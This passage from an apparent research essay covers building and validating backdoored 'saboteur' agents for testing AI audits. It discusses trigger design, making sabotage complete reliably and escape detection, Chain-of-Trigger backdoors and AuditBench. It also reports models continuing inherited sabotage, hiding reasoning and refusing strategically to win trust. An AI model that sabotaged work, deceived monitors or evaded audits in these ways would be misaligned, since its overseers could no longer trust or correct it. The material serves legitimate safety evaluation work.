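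Like any rate per call, these averages don't show whether the sabotage is spread over all episodes or concentrated in a few. A chart with one row per episode and one square per call would show this. Using different colours for altered data, neglected errors and damage to other projects would also show how the sabotage changes in form and spread. Marking each compaction on the rows helps to separate drift from a lost trigger, since a sharp drop in sabotage straight after a compaction suggests that the compaction removed the trigger name.

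Late points on the curve are usually based on fewer episodes, because some have already ended. The builders should print the episode counts below the curve and group the calls into blocks, as in the table. They should compute error bars by resampling whole episodes, because neighbouring calls are far from independent.

The same plot should include two lines for the control model. The first comes from complete control runs with the name present, and shows how often ordinary work looks like sabotage. For the second, the builders copy the saboteur's history at selected calls and let the control model write the next action, as Xia and colleagues did with their clean models. If the control model sabotages nearly as often as the saboteur on those histories, the transcript is sustaining the behaviour. An auditor who resumes the saboteur from a fresh context would then see much less sabotage than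 in the original run, unless the name triggers it again.

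## Sabotage begun and then abandoned

A saboteur can also stop abruptly, long before gradual drift sets in. Suppose the Tamarack agent corrupts a table of scores and then restores the original before writing its report. The episode counts towards the trigger rate, but the team still gets a correct result. The builders can tell from a low completion rate that episodes like this keep happening, but not why the agent stops.

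### Four reasons for stopping

| Reason | What the transcript shows | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Change of course | The agent restores the data, refuses to continue, or tells the user what it did | Resume the episode several times and see whether it usually does this |
| Missing cue | The agent goes back to ordinary work without comment, and a cue it was trained to expect is absent | Put the cue back |
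| Obstacle or lack of skill | Error messages and repeated attempts, then a workaround or nothing | Give the control model a harmless task of the same difficulty |
| Out of steps | The last tool calls still advance the sabotage | Resume with more steps |

Existing coding schemes are too coarse to separate abandoned sabotage from failed sabotage. *TAMAS* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on groups of agents, distinguishes agents that refuse at once, agents that act and then refuse, and agents that act and then fail. It counts a response as a refusal only if it mentions ethical, legal or moral grounds. A saboteur that quietly restores the data would therefore be coded as having tried and failed, as would one that meets an error or runs out of steps.

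Unmodified agents sometimes refuse partway through a harmful task. *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025) describes an agent that collected public background information and saved notes, then refused when the next step was to create a false identity. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) tested agents that operate phones and found markedly higher refusal rates over the whole run than at the first step. A single-step test of a saboteur could likewise miss late refusals.

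However, a refusal late in a long episode may have little to do with ethics. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added up to 200,000 random tokens after the description of a harmful task. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%, while Grok 4 Fast's fell. The researchers suspect that something other than safety training caused some of these refusals. Only a small share of refusals came after the agent had started work.

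A refusal also doesn't always mean that a saboteur has given up. In a transcript that Treutlein and colleagues published, an employee presses one of their saboteurs to deploy a model without authorisation. In its reasoning, the saboteur mentions a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic, then considers that refusing might build trust and bring more autonomy for later sabotage, and it refuses. A grader that read only the final message would record good behaviour and miss the possibility that the saboteur was delaying its sabotage.

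### Continuing another model's sabotage

*Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (Kirk, Souly and colleagues), published by the UK AI Security Institute in April 2026, tested whether four Claude models would finish sabotage that was already under way. The models were Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and a preview of Opus 4.7. No sabotage had been planted in these models.

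The test builds on a suite of 297 scenarios in which a model works alone as a research agent inside an AI company. The scenarios vary in the purpose of the research, the method, and whether the work threatens the model's continued operation. In an earlier version by Souly and colleagues, for example, the purpose might be to make a model less inclined to preserve itself, and the method might be writing training data or choosing a monitor. The researchers created the threat by giving the model being modified the same name as the model they were testing. The newer suite runs the models inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Petri, an auditing tool that uses other language models to simulate parts of the environment.

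For the continuation test, a separate model generated trajectories containing the beginnings of sabotage, and the researchers refined them to make them realistic. They cut the trajectories at various points and gave each one to the tested model as its own task history, including reasoning and actions that showed intent to sabotage. They then checked whether the model pointed out and corrected the earlier problems or actively continued the sabotage.

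Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and the Opus 4.7 preview in none. When Mythos Preview continued from a history that included reasoning about sabotage, its private reasoning disagreed with its visible output in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. None of the four models sabotaged anything when they started from a clean history.

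The zero for Opus 4.7 is a little less reassuring because suspicion of a test may explain part of the model's good behaviour. UK AISI's summary of the work, *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, reports that all four models could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when asked. Even unprompted, the Opus 4.7 preview raised the possibility of a test notably often.

These figures give the Tamarack agent's builders a baseline. If their control model continues half-finished sabotage in 4% of cases and the Tamarack agent does so in 70%, the planted training accounts for most of the difference. The figures can't predict the Tamarack agent's rate, because the tested models hadn't learned to sabotage and hadn't written the histories they inherited. The baseline also depends heavily on the setup, and was at least 40% for the inherited harmful runs that Wu, Ying and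 colleagues tested.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) scored stopping and confessing separately in a second continuation test, reported in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They took 500 synthetic transcripts of serious misconduct, including research sabotage, and cut each one before a message chosen at random from the last quarter of the messages that showed the misconduct. The tested model then wrote one response. About 6% of GPT-5.2's responses continued the misconduct, compared with about 24% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 42% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku. Claude Opus 4.5 acknowledged the earlier misconduct in about 48% of its responses, but most models did so in fewer than 10%. Some models might have confessed later, since the test ended after one response, but builders who search transcripts for confessions would probably miss most of the episodes in which a saboteur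 abandoned the sabotage.

Models can also recognise that they didn't write the earlier messages in an episode. When Wang and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 afterwards, it disowned those messages in 88% of cases. They had no genuine misconduct by the same model for comparison, so part of that figure may reflect reluctance to admit misconduct. Either way, a saboteur should resume its own episodes, not ones written by another model.

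### A cue for every step

Qiu and colleagues deliberately trained agents to stop when a cue is missing. Their Chain-of-Trigger method, from October 2025, planted a three-step behaviour in agents that shop on a simulated website. The agent was meant to ignore the user's request and choose the most expensive item. The first cue was a rare string in the request. When the agent acted on it, a page containing the second cue came up, and acting on that brought up the third.

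The agent should take harmful step k only if

c_k is in the current observation, and it has already seen and acted on c_1, …, c_{k−1} in order

where c_k is the kth cue. If a cue is missing or comes out of order, the agent should make a "rollback" move that takes it off the harmful path.

The researchers taught this rule with histories cut off at different steps, each paired with the correct next action. Examples of honest shopping made up the largest share. The rest were intact chains, paired with the next harmful step, and chains with a cue missing or out of order, paired with a rollback.

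Each step was scored separately on a test set of 393 trajectories, and the three scores were then averaged. But an agent has to complete every step to do the damage, so the product of the scores is a better estimate of how often it finishes the sabotage. The last column is based on the assumption that each score measures success when the earlier steps have succeeded.

| Model | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Reported average | Product |
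|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLM-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AgentEvol-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 95% | 100% | 98% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99% | 98% | 95% | 97% | 92% |

With three steps, the difference between the average and the product is small. With ten steps at 95% each, the average would still be 95%, but the product would be 60%.

The result for a fifth model, which reads images of the website, is unclear. The summary of its results gives 100% for the third step, but the detailed breakdown gives 75%. The summary figures match AgentLM's in every column, so they are probably a copying error. If so, the product would be about 74%.

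The four text models almost never took a harmful step on an incomplete chain, with a highest rate of 4% in the main tests. In a variant with a different first cue, however, AgentLM took the third step in 20% of tests where only the first two cues were present. It had apparently learned to some extent to follow the second step with the third, even without the third cue.

Llama did not always return to the task when it stopped the sabotage. When the second cue was missing but the first and third were present, it never took the harmful step, but it made the rollback move only 57% of the time. Transcripts with a missing cue can therefore be messier than the training rule implies.

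For the Tamarack agent, a chain would reduce accidental sabotage but give the agent more chances to stop. If it recognises each of five cues 95% of the time, it gets through all five in only 77% of episodes. Compaction could also break the chain by removing the record that the agent had acted on an earlier cue. A project name that reappears with every result avoids both problems, because each appearance is enough by itself.

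### The cut-and-resume test

To find out where the agent gives up, the builders can return to a point in a sabotaged episode and run it again from there many times. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, did this with ordinary coding agents that had failed a task. They estimated

V(h_t) = P(success | h_t, B − t steps left)

where h_t is everything that has happened up to step t, and B is the limit on steps. A sharp fall in V between two steps locates where the agent lost the task. In a saboteur's case, "success" means that the intended damage reaches the submitted work.

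After the Tamarack agent begins its sabotage, three stages might remain: finishing the data corruption, running the evaluation without repairing the data, and submitting the misleading score.

1. Run triggered episodes and keep those in which sabotage begins.
2. Save the files and the agent's context when sabotage begins and after each completed stage.
3. From each saved point, sample new continuations until the agent completes the next stage or the episode ends.
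4. Calculate the share of continuations that complete each stage.

If the three shares are 0.95, 0.80 and 0.70, then

completion rate = 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.70 ≈ 0.53

Raising the last share to 0.90 would increase completion to 68%, while raising the first to 1.00 would increase it only to 56%. The builders should therefore start with what happens between the evaluation and the report.

The test doesn't save much compute here. With 100 independent continuations per stage, the standard error of the completion rate is about 4.6 percentage points. With roughly the same compute, the builders could run 100 episodes from the start of the sabotage to the end and get a standard error of 5 points. Testing stage by stage has a much larger advantage when completion is rare. If each stage succeeded only 20% of the time, the completion rate would be 0.8%, and the stage-by-stage estimate would be about three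 times as precise as the one from start-to-end runs. Continuations from the same few episodes resemble one another, so the builders should save states from many different episodes.

Multiplying the stages' success rates can also give too low an estimate. In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) compared this kind of estimate with complete runs on ten tasks. When they counted only runs that passed every stage in order, the estimate was accurate for nine. When they counted any run with the right final answer, seven true success rates fell outside the estimate's 97.5% interval, and the method consistently underestimated. The method assumes one fixed sequence of stages, so it misses runs that succeed another way, such as by completing the stages in a different order. The Tamarack agent could also reach its goal by a different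 route, repairing the data and then misreporting the score. A few dozen complete episodes would show this, because their completion rate would be clearly above the product.

A resumed episode has to match the original at the point where it resumes. *SPROUT* (2026), a training method for coding agents, saves the files and the matching context after every turn, and forbids background processes so that nothing is running during the save. Each continuation works on its own copy of the files. Shen and colleagues instead repeated the recorded commands and discarded any run whose output or files differed from the record. They could reconstruct 70 of 94 runs, and the rest printed values that changed each time. Discarding such runs could bias a test of sabotage if the discarded runs involve particular kinds of work.

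Wang and colleagues found that their evaluation software sometimes added tags to saved messages when it sent them back to a model. The tags didn't appear in the transcript viewer, but Claude Opus 4.5 cited them as evidence that it hadn't written the messages. Builders should therefore inspect the raw requests.

Asking a language model to read the transcript and mark where the sabotage failed would be much cheaper, but this works badly for ordinary failures. Shen and colleagues asked four leading OpenAI models to mark the first mistake in 47 failed runs, and only 7 of 188 answers named the step where the chance of success fell most. At about two-thirds of the marked steps that the researchers tested, the chance didn't fall at all. An open refusal is easier to spot than a wrong diagnosis of a bug, but it may be no easier to spot that an agent has stopped pursuing the sabotage without saying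 so.

Their own method used an average of 331 continuations per failed run. They first ran eight at regularly spaced points, then added more between neighbouring points whose estimates differed by at least 0.25. Builders who only need to know which stage fails can use far fewer.

Once researchers know the stage, they can change one thing at a time. Shen and colleagues ran some continuations with the full step limit instead of the remaining steps, to check whether a lack of time explained the unfinished work. If extra steps restore the Tamarack agent's completion rate, the agent was running out of time. If restoring a missing cue has that effect, the problem is the trigger. An obstacle is harder to rule out, because agents leave honest work unfinished too. All four Claude models in the continuation test sometimes completed only part of their tasks. If the control model also fails at a harmless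 job of the same difficulty, the saboteur probably lacks the skill. If none of these explanations fits, and the agent keeps repairing its damage or refusing to continue, its original training is probably overriding the planted behavior.

### Repairs and their effect on the audit

The simplest fix is to plan sabotage with fewer stages. If the agent completes each stage 80% of the time, going from three stages to two raises the completion rate from 51% to 64%. The auditor then has fewer suspicious actions to find, although each may have to do more damage and so stand out more. The audit is also a weaker test of whether auditors can connect several small actions that look harmless separately.

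In the extreme case, the sabotage is a single tool call that makes the result misleading by itself, which leaves the agent almost no time to change course. An auditor who reads samples of a long transcript could easily miss the call, though rerunning the evaluation might reveal it at once. The call should come late in the episode, because a competent data cleaner may unintentionally repair earlier sabotage. This is a realistic enough model of a cautious saboteur, but not of one that follows a plan over hundreds of calls.

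If the builders want to keep the longer plan, they can train the agent from interrupted episodes, starting at saved points where it tends to give up and showing it how to finish. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar method for making demonstrations of long computer tasks that an agent rarely completes in one attempt. The system saves the workspace and context whenever the agent passes a stage, retries the next stage from there, and checks the complete result at the end. It leaves failed attempts out of the accepted demonstration.

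This training could make the agent continue any damage it finds in its history, including an accidental mistake in an episode without the trigger. The builders should therefore add histories that contain such a mistake and end with the agent repairing it. The training's effect on ordinary work is hard to predict. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, adding broken chains to the honest training examples raised AgentLM's success at honest shopping from 56% to 68% but lowered Qwen3's from 18% to 10%.

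An agent trained to finish its sabotage is also harder to catch, because it no longer confesses or leaves a half-repaired table behind. Testing with such an agent is probably right if the auditors need to be ready for a determined saboteur, but it is too severe if they expect a model with mixed motives, which might well abandon the sabotage partway.

With partial credit, the builders leave the agent unchanged and record how far each act of sabotage got. Suppose the agent begins sabotage in 100 episodes and completes it in 53. An auditor flags 40 of those 53 and 45 of the 47 abandoned attempts, many of which contain a refusal or a confession. The overall detection rate is 85%, but the rate for completed sabotage is only 75%. The builders should report the two groups separately, because otherwise an agent that often gives up will make the audit look better than it is.

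Partial credit can also serve as a reward in reinforcement learning, where an agent that rarely finishes would otherwise get almost no signal. The reward for the last stage has to outweigh the others, or the agent may learn to collect credit for the early stages and stop.

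## Checking a planted saboteur before an audit

The Tamarack agent may now finish its sabotage reliably in its builders' own tests. The auditors will use other tasks and perhaps other software, so the builders should run an acceptance test first:

1. Write down what counts as sabotage, how to grade it, and the rates the agent must reach.
2. Run the agent on unseen tasks with the trigger, without it, and with near-misses.
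3. Run the control model on the same tasks.
4. Repeat the runs at the audit's full episode length, with the auditors' agent program, tools and compaction settings.
5. If a rate falls short, find the step that fails.
6. Repair that step.
7. Test the repaired agent on fresh tasks.

The requirements have to come first, because builders who set them after seeing the results will tend to choose ones the agent meets. The Tamarack agent's requirements might look like this, with invented results:

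| Measure | Requirement | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger rate | Lower end above 75% | 46 of 50 | 81–97% |
| False-trigger rate, unrelated projects | Upper end below 5% | 0 of 80 | 0–4.6% |
| False-trigger rate, near-misses | Upper end below 5% | 1 of 80 | 0.2–6.7% |
| Completion rate | Lower end above 50% | 34 of 46 | 60–84% |

This agent fails because it misfired once on a near-miss. With one misfire, the builders would need 110 near-miss episodes to bring the upper end of the confidence interval for the misfire rate below 5%. They could have planned for 110 from the start, but if they keep adding episodes until the agent passes, the interval no longer has its stated coverage.

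Retesting creates a similar problem. If an inadequate agent has a 10% chance of passing any one test, it has a 41% chance of passing at least one of five (1 − 0.9⁵). Builders should therefore set aside a final group of tasks before training and not use it until they think the agent is finished. The group should include whole kinds of task that the agent hasn't seen.

### What else to compare

A good control model is also trained on the trigger. Kane and colleagues planted behaviours in five chat models, such as ignoring obvious dangers, and used a sentence saying that nobody reviews the replies as a trigger. They trained each control on prompts containing the same sentence, but always paired with good answers. If a planted model and its control respond differently to triggered prompts, the difference therefore can't come from the wording of the trigger alone. The controls weren't a perfect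 match, because the planted models had about twice as many training examples.

Kane and colleagues also tried ten ways of making each model reveal its behaviour without the trigger. The planted models revealed it no more often than the controls, which is the result builders of a hidden saboteur want.

The saboteur should otherwise resemble the original model. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes three criteria: the model reliably shows the planted behaviour, keeps its general abilities, and produces natural text and internal activity. It lists Szablewski and colleagues among those who explicitly reported only the first. Loss of ability is hard to rule out with few episodes. If the Tamarack agent completes 62% of 80 honest tasks and the control model completes 66% of another 80, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 19 points worse than the control to 11 points better.

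Unnatural text can make an audit too easy. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026) examined several sets of model organisms, including smaller *AuditBench* models trained on documents about a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Those models mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional maker in 15.2% of 18,584 completions. In a sample of 300 such mentions, 41% were unrelated to the prompt, and about half of those also described the hidden behaviour as if it were documented fact. Such descriptions therefore appeared in roughly 3% of all completions, often enough for a patient auditor to identify the behaviour without ever seeing it.

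Arcadia Alignment also found that most of the organisms it tested had less coherent preferences than the original models and followed instructions less well. One commenter thought this was weak evidence of general damage, since some of these models were meant to be unusual assistants, but agreed that their planted quirks were more conspicuous than they should be for auditing tests. The Tamarack agent's builders should at least check whether the project name appears in its unrelated work.

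### Rehearsing the audit's conditions

A model can pass a test in one format and fail in another. Arcadia Alignment found that one of the smaller *AuditBench* models used its reasoning format correctly only 56% of the time, compared with 100% for the original. An *AuditBench* author replied that the team had trained those models in a new chat format without reasoning, which probably explained the fault. The researchers also always test the *AuditBench* models with standing instructions to act as PRISM-4, so a test without those instructions might well give different results.

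More realistic conditions don't always change behaviour. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave an automated auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. Their score for how well audit transcripts pass for real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the tested models cheated about as often as before. The Tamarack agent is probably more sensitive to such changes, because its trigger depends partly on what the evaluation tool prints.

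To save money, the builders can test agents in short episodes first and run full-length ones only for agents that pass. When a long run fails, the four rates and the cut-and-resume test show where to look for the cause.

### *AuditBench* and a stricter screen

*AuditBench* consists of 56 models made from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. They cover 14 behaviours, such as inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers made four models for each behaviour, combining two ways of planting it (3,000 demonstrations or 40,000 documents describing it) with two ways of training the model not to confess.

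To check that the planting had worked, they generated 50 scenarios for each behaviour and had a language model score the responses out of ten. A score of 5 or more counted as showing the behaviour. Each of the 56 models showed its planted behaviour more often than the untrained Llama. The test showed that the training had some effect, but it set no minimum rate or margin over the untrained model.

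An automated investigator then tried to identify each behaviour, with 16 runs for every combination of model and tools and ten guesses per run. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best tool. The training method mattered at least as much as the choice of tool. Across all the tools, the investigator succeeded in an average of 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents with the weaker training against confession, and 22.2% on models trained on demonstrations with the stronger training.

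One of the behaviours has a trigger much like Tamarack. The model gives entirely positive feedback, but only to researchers at Anthropic. The investigator rarely found this behaviour through ordinary chat, probably because it seldom supplied the trigger. With a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another, because the model invented users who worked at Anthropic.

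In November 2026, Kane and colleagues reported a stricter check of 13 smaller *AuditBench* models, made from Qwen3-14B. They had registered two requirements in advance:

- the model shows its behaviour on more than 50% of trigger prompts;
- the lower end of the 95% interval for its margin over unmodified Qwen3-14B is above 20 percentage points.

Seven of the 13 passed. The six that failed were meant to defer to mistaken users, flatter them, promote the model itself, favour Russia, write reward functions that an AI could exploit, or hide messages in synthetic data.

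The second requirement is harder to meet than a plain 20-point margin. Suppose a planted model shows its behaviour on 60% of prompts and the original on 25%. With 50 prompts for each model, the interval for the 35-point gap starts at about 17 points, so the planted model fails. With 200 prompts each, it starts at about 26 points, and the same model passes. A planted model can also fail because the original already shows the behaviour often. If the original flattered users 85% of the time, the gap could be at most 15 points.

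A model that fails this screen may still pass *AuditBench*'s own tests. *AuditBench* reports that the Qwen models did show their planted behaviours, but it used different scenarios, a different grader and two-turn conversations, whereas Kane and colleagues graded single replies. The number of turns may matter for deference to users, which seems to show more clearly over several turns. On the Llama versions, the investigator identified this deference in 17 of 64 runs with ordinary chat and in 41 of 64 when it could read transcripts of longer automated conversations.

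Neither requirement limits false triggers, although Kane and colleagues wrote matched prompts without the trigger. The prompts in their best pair differ by one word, the user's employer, which is Anthropic in one and OpenAI in the other. The animal-welfare pair is much less closely matched, pairing a question about rat traps with one about a leaking garage. The builders of the Tamarack agent should use closely matched pairs like the first and add a limit on false triggers.

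All these results come from chat models. If almost half of a carefully made set of chat models can fail a screen based on single replies, builders should expect many agents to fail a screen that requires them to make hundreds of tool calls and complete the sabotage.

### Anthropic's overt saboteurs

In a January 2026 study, Treutlein and colleagues followed planted saboteurs from training to a blind audit. They wanted to know whether Anthropic's usual pre-release checks would catch a model that sabotaged the company without trying hard to hide it.

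The researchers trained the saboteurs by system-prompt distillation. They gave a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, already trained on internal company knowledge, standing instructions to sabotage work belonging to Anthropic. For each piece of real internal work, the model planned in a private scratchpad and then wrote the next response. They removed the instructions and the scratchpad and trained the model on what remained, so that it would behave this way without being told to. For work unrelated to Anthropic, they trained it on responses written without the sabotage instructions.

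| Model | Training after internal knowledge | Flagged by the automated auditor alone |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 Internal | None | No |
| Claude Constitution | Documents based on Anthropic's principles for Claude | No |
| Coding and questions | Subtle sabotage of coding work and answers | No |
| Documents and coding | Documents giving a motive for sabotage, then subtle sabotage of coding work | No |
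| Egregious coding | Blatant sabotage of coding work | Yes |

Before the audit, the researchers tested all five models on unseen work, some related to Anthropic and some not. They had each model redo single turns from coding sessions inside the company and from Claude Code users. One grader looked for any flaw that might indicate sabotage, and another looked only for clear signs, such as destruction that no mistake could explain. The first grader found some suspicious flaws even in the benign models, so its figures mean little without those models as controls. The second flagged each saboteur some of the time and never flagged a benign model.

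The sabotage spread to related tasks. The two saboteurs trained without internal questions and answers also gave worse answers to questions about Anthropic. Sabotage appeared in ordinary users' coding sessions too, though the two subtle saboteurs showed clear sabotage there less than 1% of the time. The models' scores on ability tests didn't differ significantly.

For the audit, Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. A human auditor then had two hours to study the results and classified all five models correctly. The auditor put the probability of being a saboteur above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. Random guessing would classify all five correctly about 3% of the time.

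Working alone, the automated auditor identified only the egregious saboteur. It almost always noted the sabotage by the other two in its summaries of individual transcripts, but lost that evidence when it combined thousands of summaries and averaged their scores. The human auditor found most of the incriminating examples by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

The choice of controls made the audit harder. Both benign models misbehaved more than the released Sonnet 4.5, and one gave a clearly misleading report while acting as a monitor. If the automated auditor had compared each model with the released one, it would have flagged all three saboteurs by their scores alone. But it would also have flagged the benign models, because the scores partly reflected a side effect of the extra training.

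The lack of a completion rate for whole episodes does little harm here, because the auditor found sabotage by all three saboteurs.

The audit did well, but against fairly easy targets. The saboteurs sometimes acted in the open, and some stated their aims in their private reasoning or when the auditing agent supplied the start of a reply. Treutlein and colleagues expect it to be much harder to catch models that only do subtly poor work or that behave well whenever they suspect a test.

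### The chance that there is anything to find

A large audit can still miss a rare behaviour. Suppose an auditor collects 2,100 transcripts of one saboteur, and 5% of them, or 105, reach the context that should set off the sabotage. If the trigger rate is 1%, the chance that at least one transcript contains sabotage is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁵ ≈ 0.65

So even a perfect auditor would find nothing 35% of the time. The next table adds an auditor who recognises half of the sabotaged transcripts.

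| Trigger rate | Chance that any of the 105 contains sabotage | Chance that this auditor catches any |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65% | 41% |
| 3% | 96% | 80% |
| 10% | Over 99.9% | 99.5% |

These figures treat the transcripts as independent. If the 2,100 transcripts come from 700 starting instructions with three runs each, the 105 come from 35 instructions. In the extreme case where all three runs always turn out alike, the chance that they include any sabotage falls from 65% to 30% (1 − 0.99³⁵).

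The trigger rate from the acceptance test can't stand in for the rate during the audit, because the auditors choose their own tasks. The builders should grade the audit's transcripts themselves afterwards, using what they know about the planted behaviour, and report:

- how many transcripts had the trigger in the agent's context;
- in how many of those sabotage began, and in how many it was finished;
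- how many of the sabotaged transcripts the auditors flagged;
- how many of the honest ones they flagged.

The share of transcripts flagged is a poor substitute for these counts because it can change only modestly when the agent's sabotage rate changes a lot. At one threshold, the human auditors in Shenoy and colleagues' study flagged 51% of sabotaged research records and 31% of honest ones. Auditors with those error rates would flag 49% of the Tamarack agent's triggered episodes if it sabotaged 90% of them, and 35% if it sabotaged only 20%.

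An auditor can correctly flag sabotage without understanding it. In one of Shenoy and colleagues' sabotaged projects, four of five auditors fully identified one major flaw, but none found the other two. Across the study, 16 of the 33 planted flaws went unnoticed by every auditor who could have found them. If an agent sabotages its work in several ways, the builders should score each one separately.

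### How reliable a saboteur should be

A high trigger rate reduces the number of episodes the builders have to run. To get 50 sabotaged episodes, they need about 56 triggered episodes at a trigger rate of 90%, but 1,000 at a rate of 5%.

A real saboteur might act only occasionally, or only when it expects to succeed. Francis Rhys Ward's *Three types of model organism* (2026) helps explain why people disagree about how much this matters. Researchers build worst-case organisms to give a safety method the hardest possible test, natural ones to learn how misbehaviour could arise in ordinary training, and constructed ones to study directly the kind of AI they worry about. Ward puts *AuditBench* in the worst-case group. A commenter on the post adds that worst-case models need not behave very realistically, as long as they are harder to deal with than real misaligned models.

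Arcadia Alignment similarly distinguishes severity (how strongly and reliably a model shows its behaviour) from realism. It recommends severe models for testing safety methods and natural ones for understanding the behaviour. The agents that Mitrani Hadida and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning are closer to the natural kind.

*on model organisms 1* (2026) is more sceptical. It compares the models from *AuditBench* and *Sleeper Agents* to mice engineered to develop cancer. Those mice are usually young and healthy, while human cancers often occur in old people with weak immune systems. By analogy, catching a model that researchers trained to sabotage may be little evidence that they could catch one that came to do so by itself.

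I think the arguments for reliable triggering mostly outweigh those against it in a test of detection, but a 100% trigger rate is not the worst case.

An agent that sabotages every triggered episode is easier to identify than one that sabotages one in a hundred, because auditors have many examples to compare.

The builders can avoid much of this conflict by making the trigger rare and the response reliable. If the name Tamarack appears in only one episode in twenty and triggers sabotage 90% of the time, sabotage is rare for the auditors, but the builders know which episodes to check. Rare sabotage also makes false alarms a larger share of the records that auditors flag. Shenoy and colleagues' auditors knew that each record had an even chance of being sabotaged. If only 1% of records were sabotaged and the auditors' error rates stayed the same, about 1.6% of the records they flagged would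 contain sabotage.

A rare trigger doesn't reproduce a saboteur that chooses when to act. When Shenoy and colleagues let their human saboteur choose which experiments to attack, auditors identified even less of the sabotage, although the evidence is only suggestive. The Tamarack agent acts whenever it sees the name, including on tasks where the damage is easy to spot. To approximate a more selective saboteur, the builders could put the name only in tasks where earlier auditors had missed the sabotage, and report those results separately.
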